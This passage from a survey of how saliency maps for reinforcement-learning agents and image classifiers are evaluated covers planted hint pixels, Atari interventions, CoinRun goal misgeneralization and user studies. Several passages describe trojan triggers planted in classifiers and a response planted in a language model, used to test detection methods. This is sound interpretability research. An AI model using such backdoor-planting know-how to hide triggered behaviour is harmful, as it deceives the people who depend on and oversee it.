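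H should include all the hint positions, not just the lit one, because a dark pixel also gives the agent information. If the pixel for "left" is dark, the expert did not go left.

The difference in a method's saliency on the hints between the overfit agent and the control is a better measure of whether it detects reliance on them than its saliency for the overfit agent alone. Suppose one method puts 60% of its saliency on the hints for the overfit agent and 50% for the control, a difference of 10 points, while another puts 30% and 2% there, a difference of 28. The first method has the higher share for the overfit agent, but it highlights the hints almost as strongly when they are meaningless.

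This score would still favour sharp maps. The blur method's soft mask has a standard deviation of five pixels, so some of its saliency will fall outside a narrow row of hints. Grad-CAM's cells would be even wider. The experimenter could reduce this bias by counting saliency in a margin around the hints as correct, or by making the hints larger.

### Planted objects in photographs

Researchers have scored many methods in this way on image classifiers. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, to make 100,000 images. They then trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier's accuracy to chance but did not lower the scene classifier's accuracy.

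A good method should therefore give the objects much more saliency for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Yang and Kim scored methods by this difference because a method that gave every pixel zero would look perfect on the scene classifier alone. Grad-CAM did best of the saliency methods they tested.

They also varied how well a dog's presence predicted the scene. When dogs appeared in every bamboo forest but in no other scene, removing the dog cut the classifier's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, removing the dog cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM gave the dog less saliency as it became less useful to the classifier, but guided backpropagation outlined the dog every time.

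Two further scores compared images instead of models. One measured how often a method gave an uninformative object less saliency than the piece of scene it covered, which would happen about half the time by chance. The other used a dog-like patch designed to leave the classifier's output almost unchanged, and tested whether adding it also left the saliency there unchanged. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both. Most of the other methods gave the patch much more saliency than the original pixels in over 80% of the images. But the plain gradient did poorly at telling the two classifiers apart, so the ranking of methods depended on the score even though the correct answer was known.

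Grad-CAM's success may not carry over to Atari. Its coarse maps could find the pasted objects, which were a third to a half the size of the scene, but can't isolate something as small as the ball in Pong.

### Making the planted feature unavoidable

Zhou and colleagues object that a scene classifier could always rely on the scene alone, however informative the dog was, so a method that gave the dog little saliency might be right. The drop from 97% to 78% suggests that the classifier used the dog in that case, but it doesn't show how much saliency the dog should have received.

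They solved this by making everything except the planted feature useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer helped predict the label. They then altered every image with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. A classifier should score above 50% only if it used the alteration.

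Of the 100 classifiers trained in this way, 70% reached an accuracy above 95%. Almost all the saliency for these classifiers should have fallen in the altered region. None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, with an average of 69% of its saliency in altered regions that covered 40% of the image.

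The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although both were equally informative. Zhou and colleagues point out that a perturbation method such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

Most methods also failed to reflect what the classifiers were learning. A classifier had to rely more on the alteration as its accuracy rose during training, so the share of saliency on the alteration should have risen too. SHAP showed this rise most consistently, but only for watermarks. For the other methods, the trend was weak or noisy.

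The hint-pixel experiment could use the same trick. The experimenter would record the expert's games, pick a random action for each frame, encode it in the hint pixels and train an agent to predict it. The game itself would then contain no information about the right answer, so an accurate agent would have to use the hints. The agent would play badly, but this wouldn't matter because the frames would come from the recordings.

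### Hidden triggers

Another way to plant a cause is to insert a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven saliency methods on 36 image classifiers with triggers of different colours, shapes, textures, sizes and positions. Six of the methods failed to highlight the whole trigger.

In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 methods. They trained a photograph classifier to respond to small patches, for example by labelling any image with a smiley face patch as a bullfrog. The patches used for the saliency test changed the label on at least 85% of the images they were meant to affect. The classifier's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed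 these planted responses, known as trojans.

For each of 100 images, they made a correct map with 1 for every pixel under the trigger and 0 elsewhere, then measured how far each method's map was from it, pixel by pixel. They included two baseline maps, an edge detector's output and a blank map of zeros. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but most lost to the blank map almost every time. Only occlusion frequently beat the blank map.

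Casper and colleagues note, however, that a map can draw a person's attention to the trigger without covering all of it and nothing else. Such a map can score very badly on the distance measure. Each patch measured 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, so it covered 4,096 of 50,176 pixels. The blank map is wrong by 1 on each of those, a total error of 4,096. A map that gives 1 to every trigger pixel and 0.1 to every other pixel picks out the trigger perfectly, but its total error is 0.1 × 46,080 = 4,608, which is higher than the blank map's.

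However, they point out that the blank map is easy to outscore, because a method could do so by highlighting only a single pixel under the trigger. A method that scores worse than the blank map put too much saliency in the wrong places for this measure, but its map may still be informative.

In a later version of the paper, Casper and colleagues replaced the distance with the correlation between each map and the correct one, which removes this problem. They also added a second classifier. Occlusion was again the best method and the only one that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling beat the edge detector on average, by modest margins. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP did not.

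Occlusion may have succeeded partly because a square sliding across the image is well suited to finding a trigger that is a compact patch and changes the output by itself. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that work together. They also note that trojans tend to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output, so finding one may be easier than finding an ordinary flaw. A method that fails to find a trojan is therefore unlikely to find a subtler cause of the same kind, but one that succeeds may still miss it.

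Known answers can also reveal problems with other tests. *AttributionLab* (2023) includes an artificial task in which the output depends on the remainder after dividing a count of pixels by a fixed number N. Removing N counted pixels at once leaves the remainder unchanged, so an ordinary deletion test could wrongly suggest that they didn't matter. A researcher who didn't know the answer might then blame the saliency method for the test's error. To avoid this, *AttributionLab* removes pixels one at a time and compares each output with the one before.

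### Planting causes in agents that plan

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber and colleagues doubted that planted features could be used to test saliency maps for agents. Reinforcement learning has no ready-made dataset to alter, and agents don't label what is in an image. It is therefore unclear how an agent's long-term decisions should respond to an artificial feature.

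The hint-pixel experiment answers part of this objection. The expert's games provided the dataset, its actions provided the labels, and each hint had a clear meaning, namely the action to take now. But the experiment achieved this by having the overfit agents learn by imitation, not from rewards, so they could play well without planning ahead. The result doesn't show whether the blur method can find a feature that matters because of a reward many steps later.

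Experimenters can plant a feature in reinforcement learning itself. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) does this with agents that can search the web or run Python code. The training set contains 500 factual questions, which typically call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which typically call for code. The experimenters add a cue to every item in one half, so the agent may learn to pick a tool by the cue instead of by the problem. The paper studies such shortcuts, but the same agents could also be used to test saliency methods.

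In an Atari game, an experimenter could draw a cue on the screen during training and change the rewards to match. One coloured square might mean that going left earns a bonus, and another might mean that a bonus is coming whatever the agent does. An agent that learned both would need the first square to choose its action, while the second would only raise its estimate of the state's value. A map meant to explain the choice should highlight the first square but not the second. This would test SARFA's main claim directly, and delaying the bonus would make planning part of the test again.

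The experimenter would still have to confirm that the agent had learned to use the cue. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) shows how to do this in a study that traces a language model's behaviour to the training episodes that caused it. The experimenters planted a response to the nonsense word "frobnitz". In one set of three runs, retraining without the episodes that had reinforced the response lowered their measure of it by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30. Leaving out the same number of random episodes had no effect. For the hint-pixel agents, the equivalent would be to scramble the hints, then an equally large area elsewhere on the screen.

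Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program in which every step is known and gradients can pass from the screen back to the joystick. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number that can't change by a tiny amount. A gradient map would therefore miss this effect. When they used a smooth approximation for the position, the gradient for pushing right fell entirely on the cannon.

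This is a known-answer test of the game machine. Maier and colleagues don't yet rank saliency methods or study a trained agent. The zero gradient is still a useful warning, because it comes from a real Atari game and only someone who knows the mechanism can tell that it is misleading.

### When experts supply the answer

Asking people who understand the task is an easier way to get a correct answer. Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three strong tournament players, all rated above 2200, to mark the pieces that were important for that move. A piece counted as important if at least two players marked it.

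They then removed pieces one at a time and scored each piece's effect on Stockfish using SARFA, the blur method's formula, and the plain drop in Q-value. SARFA agreed best with the experts, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. This means a randomly chosen important piece would score higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The area was still 0.92 after the researchers removed from each position a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant, and when they removed one that SARFA had scored as unimportant.

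As Huber and colleagues point out, this measures whether the maps match human reasoning, not whether they are faithful to the agent. The experts explained why the move was good without examining how Stockfish found it. The version that Puri and colleagues used searches possible continuations and evaluates the resulting positions with hand-made rules, which is very different from how a person picks out a few important pieces.

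There is still a reasonable argument for the experts' answer. If a tactic works only because a knight protects a bishop, removing the knight should lower a strong program's evaluation of the move, however the program works. In puzzles with one correct solution, the pieces that matter to the position may largely be the ones that affect a near-perfect program's choice. The test is therefore better evidence when the agent is Stockfish than it would be for an Atari agent that plays badly or has learned an odd strategy.

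But Puri and colleagues also used the marks to justify SARFA's formula, reporting that the harmonic mean agreed better with the experts than other ways of combining the formula's two ingredients. This is a good reason to use the harmonic mean for showing chess players what matters in a position, but it doesn't show that the formula follows the program's computation more closely. The marks also cover only pieces, although an empty square can be essential to a move. SARFA can't highlight an empty square in this set-up because there is nothing to remove.

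The hint-pixel agents show how far an expert's answer can be from the true one. A good Breakout player who didn't know about the hints would mark the ball, the paddle and perhaps some bricks as important. A map that highlighted only the hint pixels would get the lowest possible score against those marks, even if the agent used nothing else.

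## Do conclusions read from a map hold when the game is changed?

Most people use saliency maps on agents in which nobody has planted a cause. They might conclude from one frame that "the agent aims at the gap in the bricks". If that is true, then when the gap moves, the agent should aim somewhere else and the saliency should move too. Atrey and colleagues found in a survey that researchers rarely tested such claims, and they turned this idea into an experimental method.

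### From a reading to a prediction

They recommend writing every claim in the same form:

concept X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B

In Breakout, for example, the ball can knock a tunnel through the wall and reach the bricks at the top. A reader who sees the tunnel highlighted on a saliency map might conclude that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

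A researcher can locate X on the screen and observe B in play. R is invisible, but the researcher can use it to make predictions about frames they haven't looked at yet. The agent's weights are fixed after training, so if R explains the saliency, the tunnel should stay about equally salient when the game is changed, as long as it is still a tunnel.

To make such changes, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which the experimenter can set every part of the game state, such as the position of a brick or an enemy. The program then draws the frame in the normal way. They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

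| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Meaning of the scene | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | Adding noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | Teleporting the player |

Perturbation methods mostly rely on distortions that are not states of the game, such as a smeared ball. In causal modelling, an intervention that alters more than the experimenter intended is called "fat-hand". Whether an intervention preserves the meaning depends on the claim. For example, mirroring the board keeps "there is a tunnel" true but can make "there is a tunnel on the right" false.

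Atrey and colleagues trained agents for Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a close relative of A3C. For each altered state, they drew gradient maps, blur maps and object saliency maps, which are made by hiding one whole object at a time. They measured an object's saliency as the average score in a box around it.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In the original frame, the blur map strongly highlighted the tunnel. The researchers mirrored the bricks from left to right, and then mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. Neither change reproduced the original pattern of saliency around the tunnel. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved it and the ball to the far left, but the saliency still didn't shift with them.

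They conclude that neither the tunnel itself nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explains the saliency, which also depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. A neural network can easily learn such a dependence because its fully connected layers have separate weights for different places on the screen, and nothing makes them produce the same output for a scene and its mirror image.

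This result counts against the claim that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, but Atrey and colleagues measured how the saliency changed, not whether the agent aimed at the tunnel in its new place. They also give no statistics for this case. Toybox draws a mirrored board correctly, but an agent that has learned to play in one fixed way may never have seen such a board, so its reaction may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

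### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same situation, and an agent could use the score to track how far it had got along a memorised route.

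Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes altered the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the score over time stayed close to what it was in the unchanged game. The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in saliency.

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blur method | Gradient |
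|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

For object saliency, Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but in their full results three of the four have p-values below 0.001. Those p-values assume that the 1,000 steps are independent observations, which they are not, so the size of the correlations is more informative. Even the largest of the four, 0.274, accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. Some of that correlation may also be an artefact, because when an agent died the researchers froze its reward and set its saliency to zero, so an early death changed both at once.

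The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, since changing it affected the agent's play. But the score's saliency does not show what the agent was doing with it or how well that was working, because an agent may depend as heavily on a false score as on a true one.

### The enemies in Amidar

While watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues thought that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. To check, they first measured how each enemy's saliency changed with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured their saliency again.

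If the claim is right, saliency should fall with distance, giving negative slopes. An asterisk marks a p-value of 0.01 or less. The two methods use different scales, so their slopes aren't directly comparable.

| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blur method, ordinary play | Blur method, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.052* | −0.374* |
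| 2 | −0.001 | 0.013 | −0.043* | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.004* | −0.008 | −0.065* | −0.039 |
| 4 | −0.008* | −0.011 | −0.103* | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.001 | −0.033 | −0.062* | −0.083 |

For object saliency, two of the five slopes in ordinary play were statistically significant, but enemy 4 became more salient as it approached while enemy 3 became less salient. None of the slopes was significant when the researchers moved the enemies. They conclude that distance has at best a very weak effect on saliency, and that the pattern they thought they had seen was spurious.

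The results for the blur method are less clear. In ordinary play, all five enemies became more salient as they approached, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so blur maps alone would have supported the claim at this stage. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship also appeared for enemy 1, which had the most data. Atrey and colleagues nevertheless write that they found no correlation for this method.

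The experiment with moved enemies was also too imprecise to rule out an effect as small as the one in ordinary play. For enemy 2, the blur method's slope of 0.536 was not significant, although it was more than twelve times as steep as the slope in ordinary play. For gradient maps, the paper lists every slope after moving an enemy as exactly zero, with a p-value of zero. An ordinary regression would not produce this combination, so the zeros probably come from a problem with the measurement or analysis and are not evidence that distance has no effect.

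### What a failed prediction can mean

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber and colleagues object that when a claim fails, it is unclear whether the map misrepresented the agent or the person misread an accurate map. They add that people have to form and check each claim by hand, which takes a lot of work.

Another possible explanation in the Breakout case is that the agent did use the tunnel, but only when it was in that part of the screen. The map would then be accurate, and a narrower claim about tunnels in that position would be true.

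Checking the agent's behaviour as well as its saliency helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the experimenter moves the tunnel and records both:

| | Saliency follows the tunnel | Saliency doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent aims at the new tunnel | The claim survives | The map probably missed something the agent uses |
| The agent doesn't aim at it | The map highlights the tunnel, but the agent doesn't use it for aiming | The map may be accurate, and the claim was too general |

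Atrey and colleagues' result belongs in the right-hand column, but we can't tell which row without knowing the behaviour. The row matters for choosing a method, because only a result in the upper row would count against the blur method.

When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the maps did better, predicting which agents would play badly after the change. Even so, Beylier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still rarely test their interpretations of agents' maps by experiment.

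Experimenters could also use game-state interventions to compare saliency methods without interpreting any maps. They could take a few hundred states from ordinary play, score every object in them with each method, then remove or move each object in the game and record how much the agent's outputs change. The best method would be the one whose scores most accurately predicted those changes. This resembles a deletion test, but the agent would see properly drawn frames instead of black patches or noise.

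The comparison would still depend on which changes the experimenter chose. A method might predict the effect of removing a ghost or of moving it two squares to the left, but not both. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with a memory. Such an agent might remember the ghost that had just disappeared.

The Amidar results allow a rough comparison of the three kinds of saliency map, because all three were drawn for the same altered games. Gradient maps did best and blur maps did worst when judged by their correlation with reward. But reward is a poor measure for this comparison, because it accumulates over many steps and depends heavily on when the agent dies, while a saliency map describes a single decision.

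### Removing a feature from the network

An experimenter can also change the agent instead of the game, as the CoinRun researchers did when they suppressed the buzzsaw feature by editing the network's weights by hand. They made a similar edit to a feature that the interface had identified as a detector of enemies moving left, then tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause.

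| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits mainly caused the failures that the labels predicted. Removing the enemy feature also led to more collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies in CoinRun can change direction, so this may not be a separate fault. Removing the buzzsaw feature increased failures caused by buzzsaws more than thirtyfold, while other failures stayed almost the same. There would be no reason for this pattern if the buzzsaw label were wrong.

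When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels (last row). Removing the feature raised this rate by only about 39% as much as hiding the buzzsaws did. Repeating the edit could bring this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The researchers infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the label did not capture.

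The feature was therefore a real buzzsaw detector, but not the only one. A map that showed only this feature would have been accurate but incomplete. Few tests of saliency maps can measure such an omission. This one could because a second experiment, with invisible buzzsaws, showed the size of the full effect.

The edits test the labels of two features in one agent. They don't show that integrated gradients, which the interface used, is better than other methods, because another method might have led to the same features. A researcher could compare methods by using each one to choose a feature for buzzsaws, removing the chosen features one at a time, and seeing which removal causes the most buzzsaw failures and the fewest other failures.

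### The coin that the agent ignored

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. The interface marked the coin as raising the agent's value estimate, which in this game is roughly its estimated chance of completing the level. One feature seemed to detect coins. At one point, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, and the researchers traced the jump to a yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had apparently mistaken for a coin. These observations suggest that the agent was looking for the coin.

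For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained such agents on ordinary levels, then tested them with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent from the interface study did the same when the team tested it, so the contradiction is not just a difference between two agents.

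"Ignored" may be slightly too strong. The researchers also measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin on its way to the end, and their agents missed the real coin a little less often. *CoinRun* (2023) found a similar gap. Its standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may have nothing to do with the coin, since an agent that avoids monsters, lava and getting stuck will pass more places where a coin might be.

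Other researchers reproduced the main result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent trained on ordinary levels typically ran past a coin placed in the middle. Training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make an agent collect them wherever they were. In the ordinary levels, the coin was always at the end, so agents had no reason to distinguish the two.

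The moved-coin study then applied the interface to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. One feature had previously picked out coins, but now several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one complete run, the value estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose much more when the far wall came into view.

The original attribution may still be correct. In an ordinary level the coin stands near the final wall, so the network may have used it as a sign that the end was close. The attribution also concerned the value estimate, while a separate output chooses the actions, so the value estimate could depend on the coin even if the choice of action did not. The error would be to infer that, because the coin raises the value estimate in these levels, the agent will go to the coin wherever it is.

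The altered levels also differed in more than the coin's position, because they came from a later version of CoinRun that lacks the two small squares in which the original game displays the agent's speed. The team used the altered levels both to choose the features and to calculate their attribution, so the original coin feature might still have influenced the value estimate without being selected for display.

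Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reached a stronger conclusion about their own CoinRun agents, whose internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. They had hoped that the agents could use their internal state to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a supervisor for help, but with methods based on that state, the agents asked only after making a mistake. If their internal state does not represent the coin, a map that highlighted the coin would be wrong about these agents, even if a similar map was right about the agent in the interface study.

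### How much can attributions guarantee?

The coin is an example of a general limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a large class of methods, the attribution scores for an input don't by themselves guarantee a better-than-chance prediction of how the model would respond if one feature of that input changed.

The class consists of methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means, as before, that the scores add up to the change from the reference output, which here may be an average over several reference inputs. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

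Models with one input x show where the problem comes from. Suppose three models all output 0 at the reference, x = 0, and 1 at the actual input, x = 1. The first model's output rises steadily and keeps rising beyond x = 1. The second reaches 1 halfway and stays flat. The third climbs to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls, passing through 1 at the actual input. With a single input, completeness fixes the score at 1 − 0 = 1 for all three. But if x increases slightly from 1, the first output rises, the second stays the same and the third falls.

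Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any score and any pair of local behaviours. Suppose a user must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input. Specificity is the guaranteed probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For every rule that uses only the attribution scores,

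specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and picks at random achieves equality, for example with 0.5 for each.

The theorem requires the reference to lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black screen normally would. The possible models must include ones that behave as described near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as ReLU networks can be. The guarantee must also hold for every model in the class, including the least favourable one. Training might rarely produce the least favourable models, in which case the scores could be informative in practice.

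Bilodeau and colleagues examined the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, to see whether the problem is confined to unusual models. At x = 1, with a suitable reference distribution, a complete and linear method's score differs in sign from the slope in more than a quarter but fewer than half of cases. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance when used to determine whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

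Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better than guessing on simple tables of data, but all five methods were comparable to guessing on images. However, the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature and sampled ten pixels for each test. A method might be poor at predicting the effect of one pixel and still be useful for an object that covers fifty. None of the experiments involved trained agents.

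The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, SARFA or Grad-CAM, because they are not complete, but that doesn't guarantee they do better. The plain gradient is provably reliable for telling whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. That guarantee doesn't apply when a coin is moved from one end of a level to the middle, because the pixel changes are too large.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on inputs chosen to answer that question. For an agent, this means intervening on the game state. To learn whether the agent will follow the coin, one can move the coin in a thousand levels and count how often the agent follows it. A saliency map can still help one decide what to move, since testing everything on the screen would take too long.

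A more recent theorem concerns features that vary together, as the coin and the end of the level did in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use different features. For example, one CoinRun agent could follow the coin and another could head for the wall, and both would score perfectly in the ordinary levels. No single ranking of coin and wall would be right for both agents. A map of one agent could still be accurate, but the theorem is a reason not to assume that it also describes another agent trained on the same game.

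## Do maps help people predict or correct an agent, or only please them?

A saliency map can be faithful and still be useless to its reader. To test whether maps help, researchers may ask people to rate how clear or satisfying an explanation is, or how much they trust the agent. They may also measure how well people do on a task with a right answer, such as predicting the agent's next move. Some studies do both, such as *ReShap* (2026), in which participants predict an Atari agent's actions from a simplified version of its policy and rate their trust in its decisions on a five-point scale.

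### What to measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings alone are not enough because they record people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it serves its purpose. Ratings may also vary with how a question is worded and who answers it. Gyevnar and Towers recommend tasks that show whether an explanation changes what people can do, though each task has its own weaknesses.

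| What participants do | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Can be easy to guess, is hard to run when there are very many actions, and reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps |
| Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must write several reward functions and train an agent on each |
| Predict the agent's next sub-goal | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label them by hand |
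| Find a change to the situation that would alter the action | Checking which change is the smallest takes a lot of computation |
| Complete a task together with the agent | People may succeed without the explanation |

Researchers can also time the answers, which is easy but gives very noisy results.

A task is useless if the explanation gives away the answer. For example, asking people to predict an agent's next action is pointless if the explanation states that action. Saliency maps show neither the action nor the goal, so they suit all of these tasks.

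Gyevnar and Towers advise including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or relying on their own assumptions. They would still collect ratings, partly to check whether people's confidence matches their performance. Someone who is confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation.

### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the goal task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of individual decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of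 explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind.

The table shows the accuracy and the average ratings, from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
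| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants rated the sentence much higher than the forecast, although they did worse with the sentence. They rated it almost as clear as the video, although the video nearly doubled their accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and the ratings for ease and understanding.

With SARFA, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only about 24% of those answers were correct. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, participants most often answered that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which features matter for a goal. A saliency map also doesn't show what the agent is trying to do with an object. A ghost could be highlighted whether the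 agent is fleeing from it, hunting it or trying to run into it.

SARFA's result is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show that the maps made people worse at the task. The task also didn't suit SARFA, which is designed to explain the choice of a single action rather than a long-term goal. No group went without an explanation, but the sentence stating the next action was close to giving no explanation, and people did slightly better with it than with the map. SARFA was the only saliency method tested, so we can't tell from the results whether another would have done better.

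### Predicting the next move

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018), object saliency maps did not significantly improve people's predictions of a Ms. Pac-Man agent's moves. The 40 participants watched short clips that ended just before an important move. Half then saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw them as object saliency maps. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly, and the screenshot group 56.5%.

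This comparison put the maps at some disadvantage because they replaced the screenshots instead of adding to them. The map group could no longer see the walls or tell what each object was, and the information about the agent may have made up for that loss.

The results also varied widely across the ten test positions, which the average doesn't show. In one position, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% expected the agent to go for the cherry. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that it would go down, and gave the pellets as their reason. The map group also did better in one other position, and the screenshot group did better in a third. With only about 20 people per group and ten positions, none of these differences is firm evidence. But it would make sense for maps to help most when the agent doesn't do what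 a person would.

Iyer and colleagues also asked participants whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just seen. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they could connect the maps to the game. But the maps also showed where the objects were, and maps that marked the objects without using the agent might have worked just as well.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, set a harder prediction task. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent repeatedly had to attack one of four objects, and recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack and then saw what the agent did. One group saw no explanation, while the others then saw saliency maps, bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, or both. Because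 the explanations came after each prediction, participants could benefit only by applying what they had learned to a new situation.

No group improved over the 14 decisions, and which explanation worked best depended on the situation. In three cases, the people who had both maps and bars made the worst predictions, while those with no explanation made the best. Some participants complained that they had too much to take in. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

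Explanations in words have done better on this kind of task. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation of its behaviour and then predicted again. The paper's language-model explanations made people significantly more accurate than two simpler kinds of explanation or none. The study didn't include saliency maps, but it shows that a prediction task can reveal a benefit from explanations.

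### Understanding the agent's strategy

After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent worked, and scored the answers for correct ideas. Only people who had seen both maps and bars did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.005). Seeing bars, with or without maps, had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but the evidence for an effect of seeing maps, with or without bars, was weaker (p = 0.086).

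Maps and bars also seemed to help people notice different things. Of the fifteen participants who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen maps. This could easily be chance, since roughly half of all participants saw maps. The evidence for the bars is stronger, because all eight people who noticed that the agent wrongly expected penalties for harming its allies had seen them.

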